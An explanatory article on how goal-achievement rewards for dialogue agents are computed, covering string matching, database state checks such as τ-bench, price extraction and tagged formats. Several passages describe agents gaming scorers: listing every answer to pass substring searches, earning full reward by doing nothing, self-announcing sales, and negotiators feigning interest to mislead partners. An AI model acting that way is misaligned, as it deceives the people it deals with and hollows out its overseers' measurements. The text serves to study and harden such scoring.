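# Reward functions for scoring goal achievement in language-model dialogue: string matching, numerical extraction, prompted judges and finetuned judges

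## What a goal-achievement reward is and how training uses it

A goal-achievement reward is a number that measures how close a conversation came to achieving one participant's goal, such as making a sale, making a booking, getting a lower price or comforting someone. Developers use these rewards to compare dialogue systems and to train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward. The system being trained is a language model that holds one side of the conversation. Researchers call it the agent, or the policy when they mean the rule it uses to pick its next words. A scorer is any procedure that turns a conversation into a reward.

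Most of the difficulty in scoring goal achievement in dialogue lies in working out whether the agent reached its goal. The rules of chess settle who won, but after a conversation somebody has to judge the outcome from the text or from a record that the conversation changed.

### From a conversation to a training episode

For example, a buyer and a seller might negotiate over a second-hand bicycle. The buyer can pay at most $160, the bicycle cost the seller $100, and neither knows the other's figure. The seller opens with "I'm asking 200 for the bike." The buyer answers, "I can do 120." The seller refuses, saying, "No deal at 120." The buyer then offers "130, and I'll pick it up today." The seller accepts, saying, "All right, 130, and the 20 dollar lock is yours."

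If a language model plays the buyer, it is the agent, and this exchange is an episode, one complete conversation from the first message to the outcome. The agent's private goal is to buy the bicycle as cheaply as possible and never for more than $160, while its partner has a goal of its own. The outcome is a sale at $130 with a lock included. A scorer then assigns a reward to the whole episode.

Real training set-ups differ from this mainly in how tightly they control the format. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer on several hundred Amazon products. For a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70, the buyer's instructions set a budget of $56 and the seller's instructions gave a cost of $23.24. Each reply contained private reasoning that the software hid from the other side, a short spoken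 line, and a formal action such as an offer or an acceptance. The episode ended when the two sides reached a deal, one side quit, or six rounds had passed. A lower price gave the buyer a higher reward, calculated from its budget and the seller's cost. The reward was 0 for no deal and −1 for an offer above budget, which also ended the episode.

Goals need not involve money. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contains 90 social scenarios in which each character sees only its own goal. In one, a character wants a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. Scoring such goals relies on judgement because there is no final price to extract.

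The partner can be a person, but training needs far more conversations than people can affordably supply, so researchers use a program that plays the customer or the seller. They did this before large language models existed. In *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access*, Dhingra, Li and colleagues (2016) trained a film-search agent against a simulated user that also gave the reward: up to 2 points if the right film appeared among the top five results, −1 for failure, and −0.1 for every turn. Ranking the right film first after four turns earned 1.6. One version of the agent succeeded in 80% of simulated conversations and 74% of those with people. Another version, with more trainable parts, did best on most of the simulated tests but poorly with people, who used words the simulator didn't.

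Language models now play the partner more fluently, though Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023), in *LMRL Gym*, a set of dialogue and game tasks for reinforcement learning, warn that the models' replies may deviate drastically from human behaviour. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference by having 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with a simulator. Simulated customers gave out their details early and rarely pushed back. A reward earned in simulation therefore depends partly on the simulated user, including which model plays it. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing that model moved an unchanged agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points.

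Most designs at least keep that partner fixed while the agent learns. *SEAD* (2026), which trains a customer-service agent, gives a practical reason. A simulated customer decides whether the conversation succeeds. If training also changes the customer, the customer drifts towards accepting or refusing regardless of what the agent does.

### How the reward changes the agent

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each position it assigns a probability to every possible token. Training runs many episodes, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in well-scored episodes more probable and those in badly scored episodes less probable. The partner's words serve only as context. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains agents against a learned user simulator, leaves both these words and the output of any software tools out of the update.

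The reward usually comes once, at the end of the dialogue, and doesn't show which sentence led to it. Abdulhai and colleagues call this problem credit assignment and illustrate it with a sales agent that mentions a compelling feature of a product several turns before the customer buys. Training finds the useful sentence slowly and noisily, because over many episodes that sentence should appear more often in successes than in failures.

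Training also needs a baseline, because a reward of 5 means little unless you know what the agent normally gets. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) used a running average as the baseline in an experiment that later work on negotiating agents still builds on. Two players saw the same five to seven books, hats and balls and chatted to agree on how to divide them. Each player had private values for the items, which always totalled 10 points. At the end, each player separately stated the division. If the statements matched, each player scored the value of the items they won. If the statements conflicted or the players gave up, both scored zero.

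The agent first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people, which made it fluent but too ready to compromise. It then played 4,086 conversations against a fixed copy of that imitation model. After each conversation, training made the agent's words more likely if its points were above the running average and less likely if they were below, with more weight on later words. The partner stayed fixed because updating both sides had made their language drift away from human English.

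The trained agent averaged 7.1 points against the imitation model, which averaged 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.3, less than the plain imitation model's 4.7, because the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. A stronger version also simulated possible continuations before each reply and chose the reply that led to the best score. It beat people by 4.6 points to 4.2 but reached a deal only 57.2% of the time. Lewis and colleagues found that the agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The simulated partner gave in, but people often walked away without a deal. The agents also feigned interest in items worth nothing to them so that they could "concede" them later, a tactic nobody had programmed. Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what it stands for. None of this behavior qualifies, because the score stood only for how the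 items were divided, and the agents did win the items they were scored on.

A running average has a weakness: it lumps easy tasks together with hard ones. An agent that faces a seller with a very high cost will look bad however well it bargains. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced the remedy that many dialogue projects now use, under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt competes only with the others in its group:

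advantage = (score − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The advantage is the number training uses. Suppose the agent negotiates for the bicycle four times and a scorer gives 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is about 0.35.

| Outcome | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | −0.5 | −1.41 |
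| Bicycle for $130 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle for $130 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle for $100 | 1 | +0.5 | +1.41 |

Training makes every token the agent wrote in the fourth negotiation more probable and every token in the first less probable. The two ordinary deals have no effect, although both saved the buyer $30. (*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by three instead of four in that calculation gives ±1.22.) Liu and colleagues ran eight negotiations for each of 64 products at every training step, 512 in all.

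This arithmetic affects the choice of scorer. A judge that is too generous by the same amount every time does no harm within a group, because subtracting the mean removes the excess. An erratic judge is more dangerous, because dividing by the standard deviation can turn small differences in score into large advantages. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce almost exactly the same advantages as those in the table, so if the differences are noise, training reinforces them as strongly as it would real ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias, in which the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. *SEAD* subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. When all the scores in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from that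 task, which is a real risk with scorers that only output yes or no.

### Outcome, state of mind and conduct

The outcome of the bicycle negotiation is the sale at $130, plus the lock. A score can measure this outcome, the seller's state of mind or the buyer's conduct, and a high score on one guarantees little about the others. The seller may be pleased, or he may feel squeezed and avoid this buyer in future. The transcript contains only hints of which, since he might have given the lock away out of goodwill or just to get rid of it. The buyer's conduct includes whether the promise to collect the bicycle today was honest and whether the messages were polite and made sense. The agents of Lewis and colleagues won points while misleading their partners about what they wanted, and they annoyed people by opening a message with "Deal" and then making a counter-offer.

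*SOTOPIA* scores goal completion separately from other aspects of an agent's behavior. Its seven scales include goal completion (0 to 10), effect on the relationship (−5 to 5) and respect for social rules (−10 to 0). On the social rules scale, an agent can lose points for breaking a norm but earns none for following it.

In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, outcome and experience often diverged. The automatic reward was 1 if the company's database ended in the expected state and 0 otherwise. The people who played the customers judged 70.6% of the zero-reward conversations successful, and 33% of the full-reward conversations failed or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency and of how human the agent seemed were nearly the same for both groups of conversations. Some of the disagreement about success may come from faulty tasks, since later audits found errors in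 that version of the benchmark, and some from customers being unable to see the database. But faulty tasks would hardly explain why the quality ratings differed so little between the two groups.

### Why human raters are the reference, and where they disagree

Researchers usually check a scorer by comparing it with human ratings. There is no record to consult for comfort, persuasion or courtesy, and people are the ones the agent is supposed to serve anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues call studies with human participants the "gold standard" for multi-turn dialogue, but describe them as costly and slow. In *SOTOPIA*, crowd workers who had passed a qualification rated 200 episodes on 11-point scales and wrote down their reasons. The human score was the average over several workers.

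That average can hide a lot of disagreement. Researchers commonly report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.503 across the *SOTOPIA* ratings. In the follow-up *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), pairs of raters agreed on goal completion 80% of the time, for a kappa of 0.602. For task completion in recommendation dialogues, *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) reports a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, of 0.482 in one dataset and 0.346 in another.

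Human raters can disagree about whether a user got the task done. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, labelled 300 chatbot conversations themselves as completed, partially completed or not completed. They agreed on 62%, with a kappa of 0.25. In more than half of the disagreements, one rater chose completed and the other chose not completed. Most of these were chats with no concrete task, such as one in which the user typed "Hi" and received a greeting. Both raters had read the conversation correctly but differed over what counts as completion when there is no task.

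Judgments of feeling and style also involve taste. Raters of emotional conversations in *AttuneBench* (2026) preferred the same reply 57.6% of the time on average, not far above chance. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), individual raters called anywhere from 11.9% to 100% of user messages natural.

Careful definitions help a good deal in getting raters to agree. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, had two raters score 4,134 responses after a calibration phase in which the team refined its written criteria. The raters agreed exactly on 81% to 88% of responses across the three scales, and weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. The responses were single pieces of advice rather than long negotiations, and two people can agree closely on a rule that others would reject. Still, the result suggests that much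 of the disagreement elsewhere comes from vague questions. Because even these raters sometimes disagreed, a judge that departs from one rater's verdict may be no further from it than a second rater would be.

### Four ways to score the bicycle sale

String matching tests whether specified words or values appear in the text, here perhaps "130" or "deal" (a word that occurs only in the seller's refusal). A close relative, the state check, compares a stored record, such as a sales entry, with the correct one. Numerical extraction must distinguish the agreed $130 from the 200, the 120 and the 20, and then uses a formula to compute the reward from that price and the private limits. A prompted judge is a general language model that receives the transcript, the buyer's goal and written instructions, and returns a score that may or may not take the lock into account. A finetuned judge is a model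 whose weights developers have trained on labelled conversations, so its score for this sale depends on which features of the wording were associated with high labels in those conversations.

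## Matching strings and checking recorded states

String matching scores a conversation with the fewest resources, because it needs only a short program. The program first normalises the text, for instance by lowercasing it and rewriting "4pm" as "16:00", so that trivial differences don't matter. It then searches for a target that the developer fixed in advance, such as a word, a name or a time. The search may cover the whole transcript, one side's messages or only the last message. The program returns 1 if it finds the target and 0 otherwise.

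The bicycle sold for $130, so the correct score for that conversation is 1. Searching the transcript for "deal" returns 1, but only because the seller said "No deal at 120". If the buyer had walked away after that refusal, the search would still return 1, which would be a false positive (a failed conversation scored as a success). Searching for ACCEPT returns 0 because the seller closed the sale with "All right", which is a false negative (a success scored as a failure). Searching for "130" finds the buyer's offer, which came before any agreement. Searching only the seller's messages helps here, but it would also return 1 for "130? Not a chance." The choice between matching characters and matching whole words also matters, because the characters "20" occur in both "120" and "200".

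Paraphrase causes most of the false negatives, since people can agree to a price in far more ways than a developer can list. Negations, questions and offers cause false positives because they can contain the target phrase without making it true. Accepting more phrases tends to reduce false negatives but add false positives. For example, adding "all right" would correct the false negative in the bicycle conversation but create a false positive in one where the seller says "All right, let's forget it."

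An agent can also get a false positive by listing every possible answer. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn that a substring search ignores the surrounding text, so an agent that doesn't know a shop's closing time could pass by listing every hour of the day. They found this weakness in WebArena, a set of website tasks, where it and an unvalidated language-model judge together inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

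Developers can avoid much of this by controlling the format. Liu and colleagues required the negotiators they trained to send a formal action with each message, so the software could read an acceptance from a field where it had only one meaning. This makes the conversation less natural, and the software doesn't count an agreement that an agent states in words without the matching action.

### Recognising a correct guess in Twenty Questions

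A narrow rule can also work on free text. In the Twenty Questions task of LMRL Gym, the agent must identify one of 158 objects by asking a simulated partner yes-or-no questions. Each question scores −1 unless it correctly names the object, which scores 0 and ends the game. If the object is a river, an agent that asks whether it is an animal, whether it is an inanimate object, whether it occurs outdoors and then whether it is a river finishes with −3. Totals range from 0, for a correct first question, to −20, for an agent that never names the object, so the reward measures speed as well as success.

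A "yes" from the partner doesn't show that the agent has guessed correctly, because the partner also says yes to questions like "Does it occur outdoors?" So Abdulhai and colleagues ran each question through a program that labels parts of speech. A question counts as a correct guess only if it contains no nouns other than the target word, which must come at the end of the sentence.

The condition on nouns stops an agent from packing several guesses into one question. "Is it a lake, a road or a river?" would pass a plain search for "river", but it contains two other nouns. The condition on position excludes questions in which the agent mentions the object but asks about something else, such as "Could a river carry it?" "Is it longer than a river?" would still count as a correct guess, because its only noun comes last, although the agent is only asking about length. The rule rejects "Is it a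 stream?", which may or may not be fair. Taken literally, it also rejects "Is the object a river?", because "object" is a noun.

These false negatives do less harm in training than in a one-off test, because over thousands of games an agent can discover that "Is it a river?" earns the reward and settle on that wording. Training reinforces false positives in the same way, so a loophole becomes dangerous when it earns more reward than honest play. The comparison question doesn't earn more, since the agent still has to name the right object.

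### MultiWOZ and its incompatible scripts

Scoring gets harder when the agent must find a suitable place and pass on several facts about it. MultiWOZ is a collection of about 10,000 conversations in which crowd workers played customers and clerks arranging restaurants, hotels and trains around Cambridge. Researchers use it to compare dialogue systems by the share of conversations that pass each of two tests, Inform and Success. A conversation passes Inform if, for every service in the customer's goal, the last place or train the system offered meets the customer's constraints, such as price or location. It passes Success if the system also gave every detail the customer wanted, such as the phone number.

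The scripts compute both rates on text in which placeholders replace names and values, such as "[restaurant_name] is on [restaurant_address]". They check the details by string matching, so the system has given the phone number if the phone placeholder appears. String matching can't identify what the system offered, because the text contains no actual name. When a name placeholder appears, the scripts search the database using the constraints the system has recorded so far and treat the result as the offer.

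This method keeps a misspelt name from spoiling the score of an otherwise good conversation. But the system never has to name a real restaurant, and no customer could talk to it in this form. For each reply, the test also gives the system the human conversation up to that point instead of the system's own earlier replies. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (Nekvinda and Dušek, 2021) points out that the system must in practice produce the name at the one turn where it fits.

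The definitions can also be interpreted in different ways. Suppose the recorded constraints match four restaurants, but only two of them satisfy the customer. Some scripts would pick one of the four at random, so the system would pass half the time. Others would pass it because at least one restaurant was suitable, and others would fail it because two weren't. The scripts also disagreed about whether to ignore the remaining constraints once a name was known. Nekvinda and Dušek counted five placeholder styles among 13 systems, and some programs had turned "moderately" into "[pricerange]-ly".

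When they re-scored all 13 systems with a single script, many of the published figures moved by 10 points or more:

| System | Inform rate as published (%) | Inform rate re-scored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 95.7 | 83.4 |
| AuGPT | 91.4 | 76.6 |
| SOLOIST | 85.5 | 82.3 |
| DAMD | 76.3 | 57.9 |
| SFN | 82.7 | 93.4 |

AuGPT had appeared to beat SOLOIST by about 6 points and turned out to trail it by about as much. UBAR's published figure was so high partly because its script had used correct answers from the dataset. SFN's rate went up, so the errors weren't all flattering. (SFN also receives the customer's true constraints instead of working them out, which makes its row a poor comparison with the others.)

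A system can score high on these metrics without being a good clerk. The human clerks' replies passed Inform in 93.7% of conversations and Success in 90.9%, while LAVA, trained by reinforcement learning and supplied with the true constraints, reached 95.9% and 93.5%. Neither metric penalises repetition, and the systems trained by reinforcement learning wrote the least varied text of the 13. One of them, HDNO, used 315 different three-word sequences in the entire test, against 25,212 in the human replies, and still had a Success rate of 83.4%.

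### Comparing the final database

A state check gets around the problem of wording by examining what the agent did. The best-known example is τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark from the company Sierra, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop or an airline. The agent has tools that read and change the company's database, and a written policy that it must follow. For each task the developers worked out what the database should contain at the end. The reward is then a product of two conditions, each worth 1 or 0:

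reward = (final database equals the correct one) × (agent said the required information)

If a customer wants to exchange a shirt and also asks how many shirts are in stock, an agent that makes the right exchange but never gives the number gets a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. The information check still uses string matching and has the weaknesses described above, but the database check doesn't depend on the agent's phrasing or the order in which it asked its questions.

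Checking the recorded state is strict because agents often cannot reverse a wrong entry. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined where agents first deviated from the correct path, and separated actions that change the database from those that only read it. Each additional deviation in an action that changed the database cut the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks and up to 96% on the retail tasks. For an agent with an even chance of success, a 92% cut in the odds leaves a chance of about 7%.

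Comparing the result with a single correct record works better for bookings than for price negotiations. In the bicycle example, the correct sales entry would show a price of $130, but any price up to $160 counts as some degree of success. A developer would have to replace the exact match with a condition such as "sold for no more than $160" and decide whether an unexpected bicycle lock in the record counts as an error.

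### An agent that does nothing

Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, which the airline's policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that sends only empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it earns the full reward, 1 × 1 = 1, if the task doesn't require it to tell the customer anything specific.

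Zhu and colleagues found that such tasks made up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent that did nothing passed them all, so it scored 38% on the airline set, while an agent built on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024, scored 35%. On another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required information was text copied word for word from the database, so an agent could pass by reciting the entire database to the customer. The audit concluded that listing answers in this way could inflate scores by 40%, which is the combined share of the two groups of airline tasks.

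An unchanged database is weak evidence of success because, like the word "deal" in the bicycle negotiation, it also accompanies many kinds of failure. An agent that crashes at the first message leaves the same record as one that looks up the ticket, finds the rule and explains it to the customer. Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing also make middling scores hard to interpret. An agent that scores 50% on the airline set might have handled every impossible task correctly and only about one in five of the rest.

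Zhu and colleagues recommend that a state check cover every acceptable final state, include parts of the record that should stay the same, and require a change too complex for a trivial action to produce. An impossible task can't meet the last requirement, so its check needs further evidence, such as whether the agent looked up the ticket or gave the customer the right reason.

An agent can also fail the same tasks by trying to help. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes an airline conversation in which the agent correctly determined that it couldn't change a basic-economy ticket, then offered a new $54 flight from New York to Detroit instead. The simulated customer picked the flight and confirmed the booking with "yes". The task called for no new booking, so the conversation counted as a failure. Whether that verdict is fair depends on whether a real customer would have wanted the second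 ticket, which is hard to judge from a simulated customer who agrees to whatever the agent suggests.

A judge that reads the transcript often disagrees with a check of the final database state. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026), the two methods graded the same 99 retail conversations. They agreed on 74%, but kappa was only 0.09, which implies that they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. The comparison doesn't establish which was right, but it suggests that they measure different things. Customers in the study by Zhou and colleagues also disagreed with the reward, judging most of the zero-reward conversations successful.

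### What the corrected versions changed

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), Sierra's successor to τ-bench, added telecom tasks in which doing nothing fails. Each task is made of small faults, and each fault comes with three pieces of code. The first creates the fault, for instance by switching a simulated phone to airplane mode. The second lists the repair steps, and the third tests the result, for instance whether the phone has service. The developers' software accepts a task only if the test passes after all the repair steps and the task stays unsolved until then. The developers chose 114 of the 2,285 tasks produced this way.

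In these tasks the customer also has tools, and only the customer can switch off airplane mode. The agent has to talk the customer through it, so a check on the phone's state indirectly measures how well the agent communicates. Success rates fell by around 20 percentage points when agents had to guide a customer instead of operating everything themselves.

The telecom tasks test particular conditions instead of comparing whole databases. This accepts any route to a working phone, which removes some false negatives. But an agent that restored the service and needlessly changed the customer's plan would pass unless someone had written a condition about the plan. Simulated customers can also cause errors. Barres and colleagues found that the telecom customer made mistakes in 16% of conversations and serious mistakes in 6%, compared with 40% and 12% for the older retail customer.

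Other repairs concerned the answer keys. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, part of a public leaderboard for AI agents, keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. The other 24 had faults such as the wrong passenger's details in the expected record, ambiguous requests, and dates already in the past, which made the requested action impossible. Some keys contradicted the airline's policy, for instance by requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbade it. Such a key is worse than a noisy one because it consistently rewards agents that break the rules and fails those that follow them.

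Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon released a corrected version of the benchmark. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, published in March 2026, included many of their corrections and others from outside contributors. It replaced wrong expected actions, cleared up ambiguities and tightened the criteria. It also added banking tasks in which the agent must find the right procedure among 698 documents. Passing these tasks depends on whether the agent opened the dispute, froze the card or issued the credit, regardless of how polished the conversation was. An agent is far less likely to pass them by luck than to pass a task whose correct outcome is an unchanged ticket.

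*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly rebuilds MultiWOZ with databases that the agent can change and checks their final state, so a booking has to exist in the database to count.

### Training on state checks

State checks have become a common training reward because they take little computation and don't depend on anyone's interpretation of the text. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, with GPT-4o playing the customer and eight attempts at each task. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. They gave no credit for well-formed tool calls or other intermediate steps, arguing that agents can exploit such credit and that complicated rewards discourage them from experimenting.

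They also dropped the requirement to say particular information, because they had observed that it interfered with learning to use the tools. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that an agent learns nothing from a group of eight attempts at a task if all of them fail. An agent that gets the database right in a quarter of its attempts fails all eight about 10% of the time. If only half of its successful attempts also contain the required words, that figure rises to about 34%. Zheng and colleagues, who train simulated customers by a related method, discard groups with identical rewards and keep collecting until they have enough useful ones.

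By the audit's percentages, about 26 of the 165 training tasks already gave full reward to an agent that did nothing, and dropping the requirement added every task in which the customer only wanted an answer. Silence still earns 0 on all the tasks that require a change, so this doesn't push the agent towards silence in general. But on an impossible task, a careful explanation, a curt refusal and an empty reply all earn 1, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer the explanation.

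The largest of the trained agents, with 32 billion parameters, scored 67.3% on the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, 45.4% on the airline tasks and 28.3% on the telecom tasks. Overall, it matched or beat larger open models of the time when they answered without extended reasoning. The agent had trained on the same retail and airline businesses, though the test used revised tools and rules. Telecom was new to it, so the telecom score is a better measure of how far the training carries over to new businesses.

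Zheng and colleagues also warn that a simulated customer who reveals every constraint too early, or invents details, can steer an agent to the correct final state. They built a simulated customer that keeps an explicit list of what it still has to ask for, and compared it with the standard one using the same agent. With Qwen3-235B simulating the customer on the airline tasks, the customer's score for faithful behavior rose from 75.1 to 87.0, and the agent's success rate fell from 47.2% to 42.4%. On the retail tasks, the more faithful customer raised the agent's success rate from 50.4% to 64.4%, probably because it left out fewer of its requests.

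## Extracting a number and computing the reward from it

A negotiated price can be better or worse by degrees, unlike a booking, which is either right or wrong. Numerical extraction captures those degrees by reading the price and applying a formula to it, but either step can go wrong. A misread price produces a wrong reward, and a badly chosen formula encourages the wrong behavior even if the program reads every price correctly.

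### Searching free text for the price

The simplest way to extract a price is to search for a pattern, such as a dollar sign followed by digits, and add a rule for choosing among the matches. In the bicycle negotiation, a search for dollar signs finds nothing, because the speakers say "130" and "20 dollar lock". A search for any number finds 200, 120, 130 and 20, where the first is the asking price and the last is the value of the lock. Taking the last number before the seller accepts gives the correct 130, but the program must then recognise an acceptance, which has the same problems as string matching.

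Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran into this problem in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder in such an auction does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it, which was 90 for the strongest bidder. Their program took the first number in each reply as the bid. One model, Llama 4 Scout, wrote numbered reasoning before its bid, so the program recorded some of those numbers as bids and the model looked less truthful than it was. When they reran the auction using the last number instead, the same rule that misreads the bicycle sale, the model bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials.

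Some offers don't contain the price. *FishBargain* (Kong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How about a 20% discount?" For the bicycle this means $160, but a pattern would find 20. "Let's meet halfway" contains no number. Conditional prices, such as "130 if you throw in the lock", are harder still, because the program must also check whether the seller met the condition.

### An audit of one parser

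Albayaydh and Zhao also checked how often their parser, the program that extracts outcomes from text, missed a real agreement. Two agents chatted freely to divide 100 units each of goods A and B, which they valued differently. The parser searched the chat for the word ACCEPT and for phrases such as "60 units of A". An early, faulty version found agreement in 70% of the trials with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The repaired version found agreement in 90% of 30 new trials.

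They then read the three remaining failures. In the first, the agents had clearly agreed on a split but never wrote ACCEPT. In the second, the agent wrote ACCEPT on the same line as the split, but the parser required it on its own line. In the third, the agent added ACCEPT to its own new proposal, so it was unclear what it was accepting. Counting the first two as agreements raises the total to 29 of 30, or about 97%.

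The 70% and the 90% came from separate runs, so part of that rise may be luck. The audit covered only the failures, so the 97% depends on the 27 recorded successes being genuine. An agent that wrote ACCEPT on a separate line under its own proposal might still have counted as a success.

Missed agreements can distort comparisons between models and between formats. Llama 4 Scout reached agreement in 93.3% of its free-text trials, which looks far better than 70% but about the same as 90% or 97%. When the agents had to send their offers as JSON, a text format with named fields, every trial ended in agreement, and Llama 3.1's average score rose from 0.678 in free text to 0.758, where 1 is the highest total value the two agents could have achieved. But the free-text average includes three zeros, two of them for real agreements. If those two had scored as well as the other agreements, the average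 would be about 0.73, and the JSON format's advantage would shrink by more than half. Albayaydh and Zhao couldn't calculate the true scores because their log didn't include the agents' private values for each trial.

### Asking a language model for the offer and nothing else

A language model can cope with wording that a pattern can't. Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, built a system that coaches people in negotiation by letting them practise buying a used car from a chatbot. To find weak offers, it sends each of the person's messages to GPT-4 with nine worked examples and asks for the offer alone. The examples include these cases:

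| Message | Required reply |
|---|---|
| Offers a range, from 10k to 11k | 10000 to 11000 |
| Mentions 12,500, then asks for 13,000 | 13000 |
| Agrees to 12,000 | Accepted |
| Says the price is too high | Refused |
| Repeats the other side's figure as a question | Rephrasing |
| Says "Sure. No Problem" | No offer |

The labels distinguish a price that someone proposes from one that they accept, refuse or only repeat. The "accepted" label doesn't include a number, so the software has to look up which offer was accepted. For the bicycle, that would be the buyer's last offer, $130, and the lock would not cause an error.

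GPT-4 is given only one message at a time, which is a limitation because the meaning of a reply can depend on the message before it. For example, "Sure. No Problem" accepts an offer after "Can you do 12,000?" but not after "Can I take it for a test drive?"

Ranges cause trouble in the second step, because a formula needs a single number. ACE calls a buyer's counteroffer strong if it meets this condition:

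new offer < (previous offer + the lower of the seller's price and the buyer's limit) ÷ 2

Suppose a buyer with a limit of $13,500 first offers "11,000 to 12,000" and later offers $12,500. The later offer is strong if the first counts as $12,000, which puts the threshold at $12,750, but weak if the first counts as $11,000, which puts the threshold at $12,250.

Shea and colleagues compared the system's labels with human labels on 494 messages. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.85 for first offers and 0.73 for counteroffers. The conditions are exact, so most of the errors probably came from misreading prices or losing track of which offers to compare. Accuracy was 98% and 96% respectively, but these figures overstate the system's performance because most messages contain no offer to get wrong.

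Kong and colleagues give their extractor more information by having it read the whole chat and the product listing. It also writes out its calculation, which helps with discounts. Their agent bargains for sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Adding the extractor to a basic agent raised the share of conversations ending in a sale, as judged by GPT-4o, from 55.3% to 68.2%. The agent used the extracted price to guide its replies, not as a reward. The result suggests that keeping track of prices helps a seller, but it doesn't show how often the extractor is right.

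Extraction by a language model requires at least one model call per conversation, and one per message in ACE's design. But it is a much easier task for the model than judging the whole negotiation, and a person can check an extracted price against the transcript in seconds.

### Making the speakers state the number

The third approach has the speakers put the number in a fixed place. In the Car Dealer task of LMRL Gym, the agent is a seller, and the simulated buyer is supposed to end by stating its probability of buying and the purchase price, such as 100% and $69,500, or 0% and $0.

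Language models follow such a convention loosely in the sample conversations that Abdulhai and colleagues print. In one, the buyer puts the line in parentheses. In another, the seller states both figures in a sentence of its own. A third ends with a sale at $15,000 and no closing line. The inconsistent wording is a nuisance, but who writes the line matters more. If the reward depends on a figure the seller can write itself, the seller could learn to announce a sale at any price, so the program should accept the line only from the buyer.

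Liu and colleagues use a stricter format. Their negotiators act through an ACTION tag containing one of five moves: BUY, SELL or DEAL with a price, or REJECT or QUIT without one. A DEAL must copy the other side's earlier offer exactly, so a price counts only after both sides have stated it. The software also intercepts any message in which the seller breaks the format or goes below its own cost, so the buyer can't profit from those mistakes.

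*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids extracting the partner's decision and price from text, because a program chooses them and a language model then puts them into words. The agent under test also gives its decision and price in fields separate from its message.

These formats record only the terms they have fields for. A tag reading "[DEAL] $130" would record the bicycle sale but not the lock or the promise to collect today. The message and the tag can also disagree. If the buyer says "140 is fine" but tags an offer of $130, the scorer uses $130, while a human seller would expect $140. Since people don't end their messages with tags, an agent trained this way needs an extractor, or an app with an offer button, before it can negotiate with them.

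There is little direct evidence on how much a forced format reduces naturalness. Abdulhai and colleagues had 16 people rate the naturalness of sample conversations from 1 to 5. About 72% of the ratings for Car Dealer were 3 or higher, compared with about 49% for Twenty Questions, where the partner can only answer yes or no. The two tasks differ in so many other ways that this comparison is only weak evidence of an effect from the format.

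Requiring a format can also change how agents bargain. In Albayaydh and Zhao's trials, Llama 4 Scout's agreements achieved 76% of the best possible joint value in free chat and about 84% in JSON. Results from a tagged negotiation may therefore not carry over to an ordinary conversation. A strict format also doesn't guarantee a usable result. In another of their tasks, three agents had to agree in JSON on who would do each of five jobs, and only 1 of 24 trials succeeded. The format may have contributed to the failures, but the agents also had only six rounds to settle on exactly the same list.

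### From the price to the reward

Once the program has a price, Liu and colleagues compute the buyer's reward as

R = (B − P) ÷ |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, P the agreed price and C the seller's cost. The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. The program then clips the result, which means that it replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. Outside the formula, no deal earns 0, and a message in the wrong format earns −1, just as an offer above budget does.

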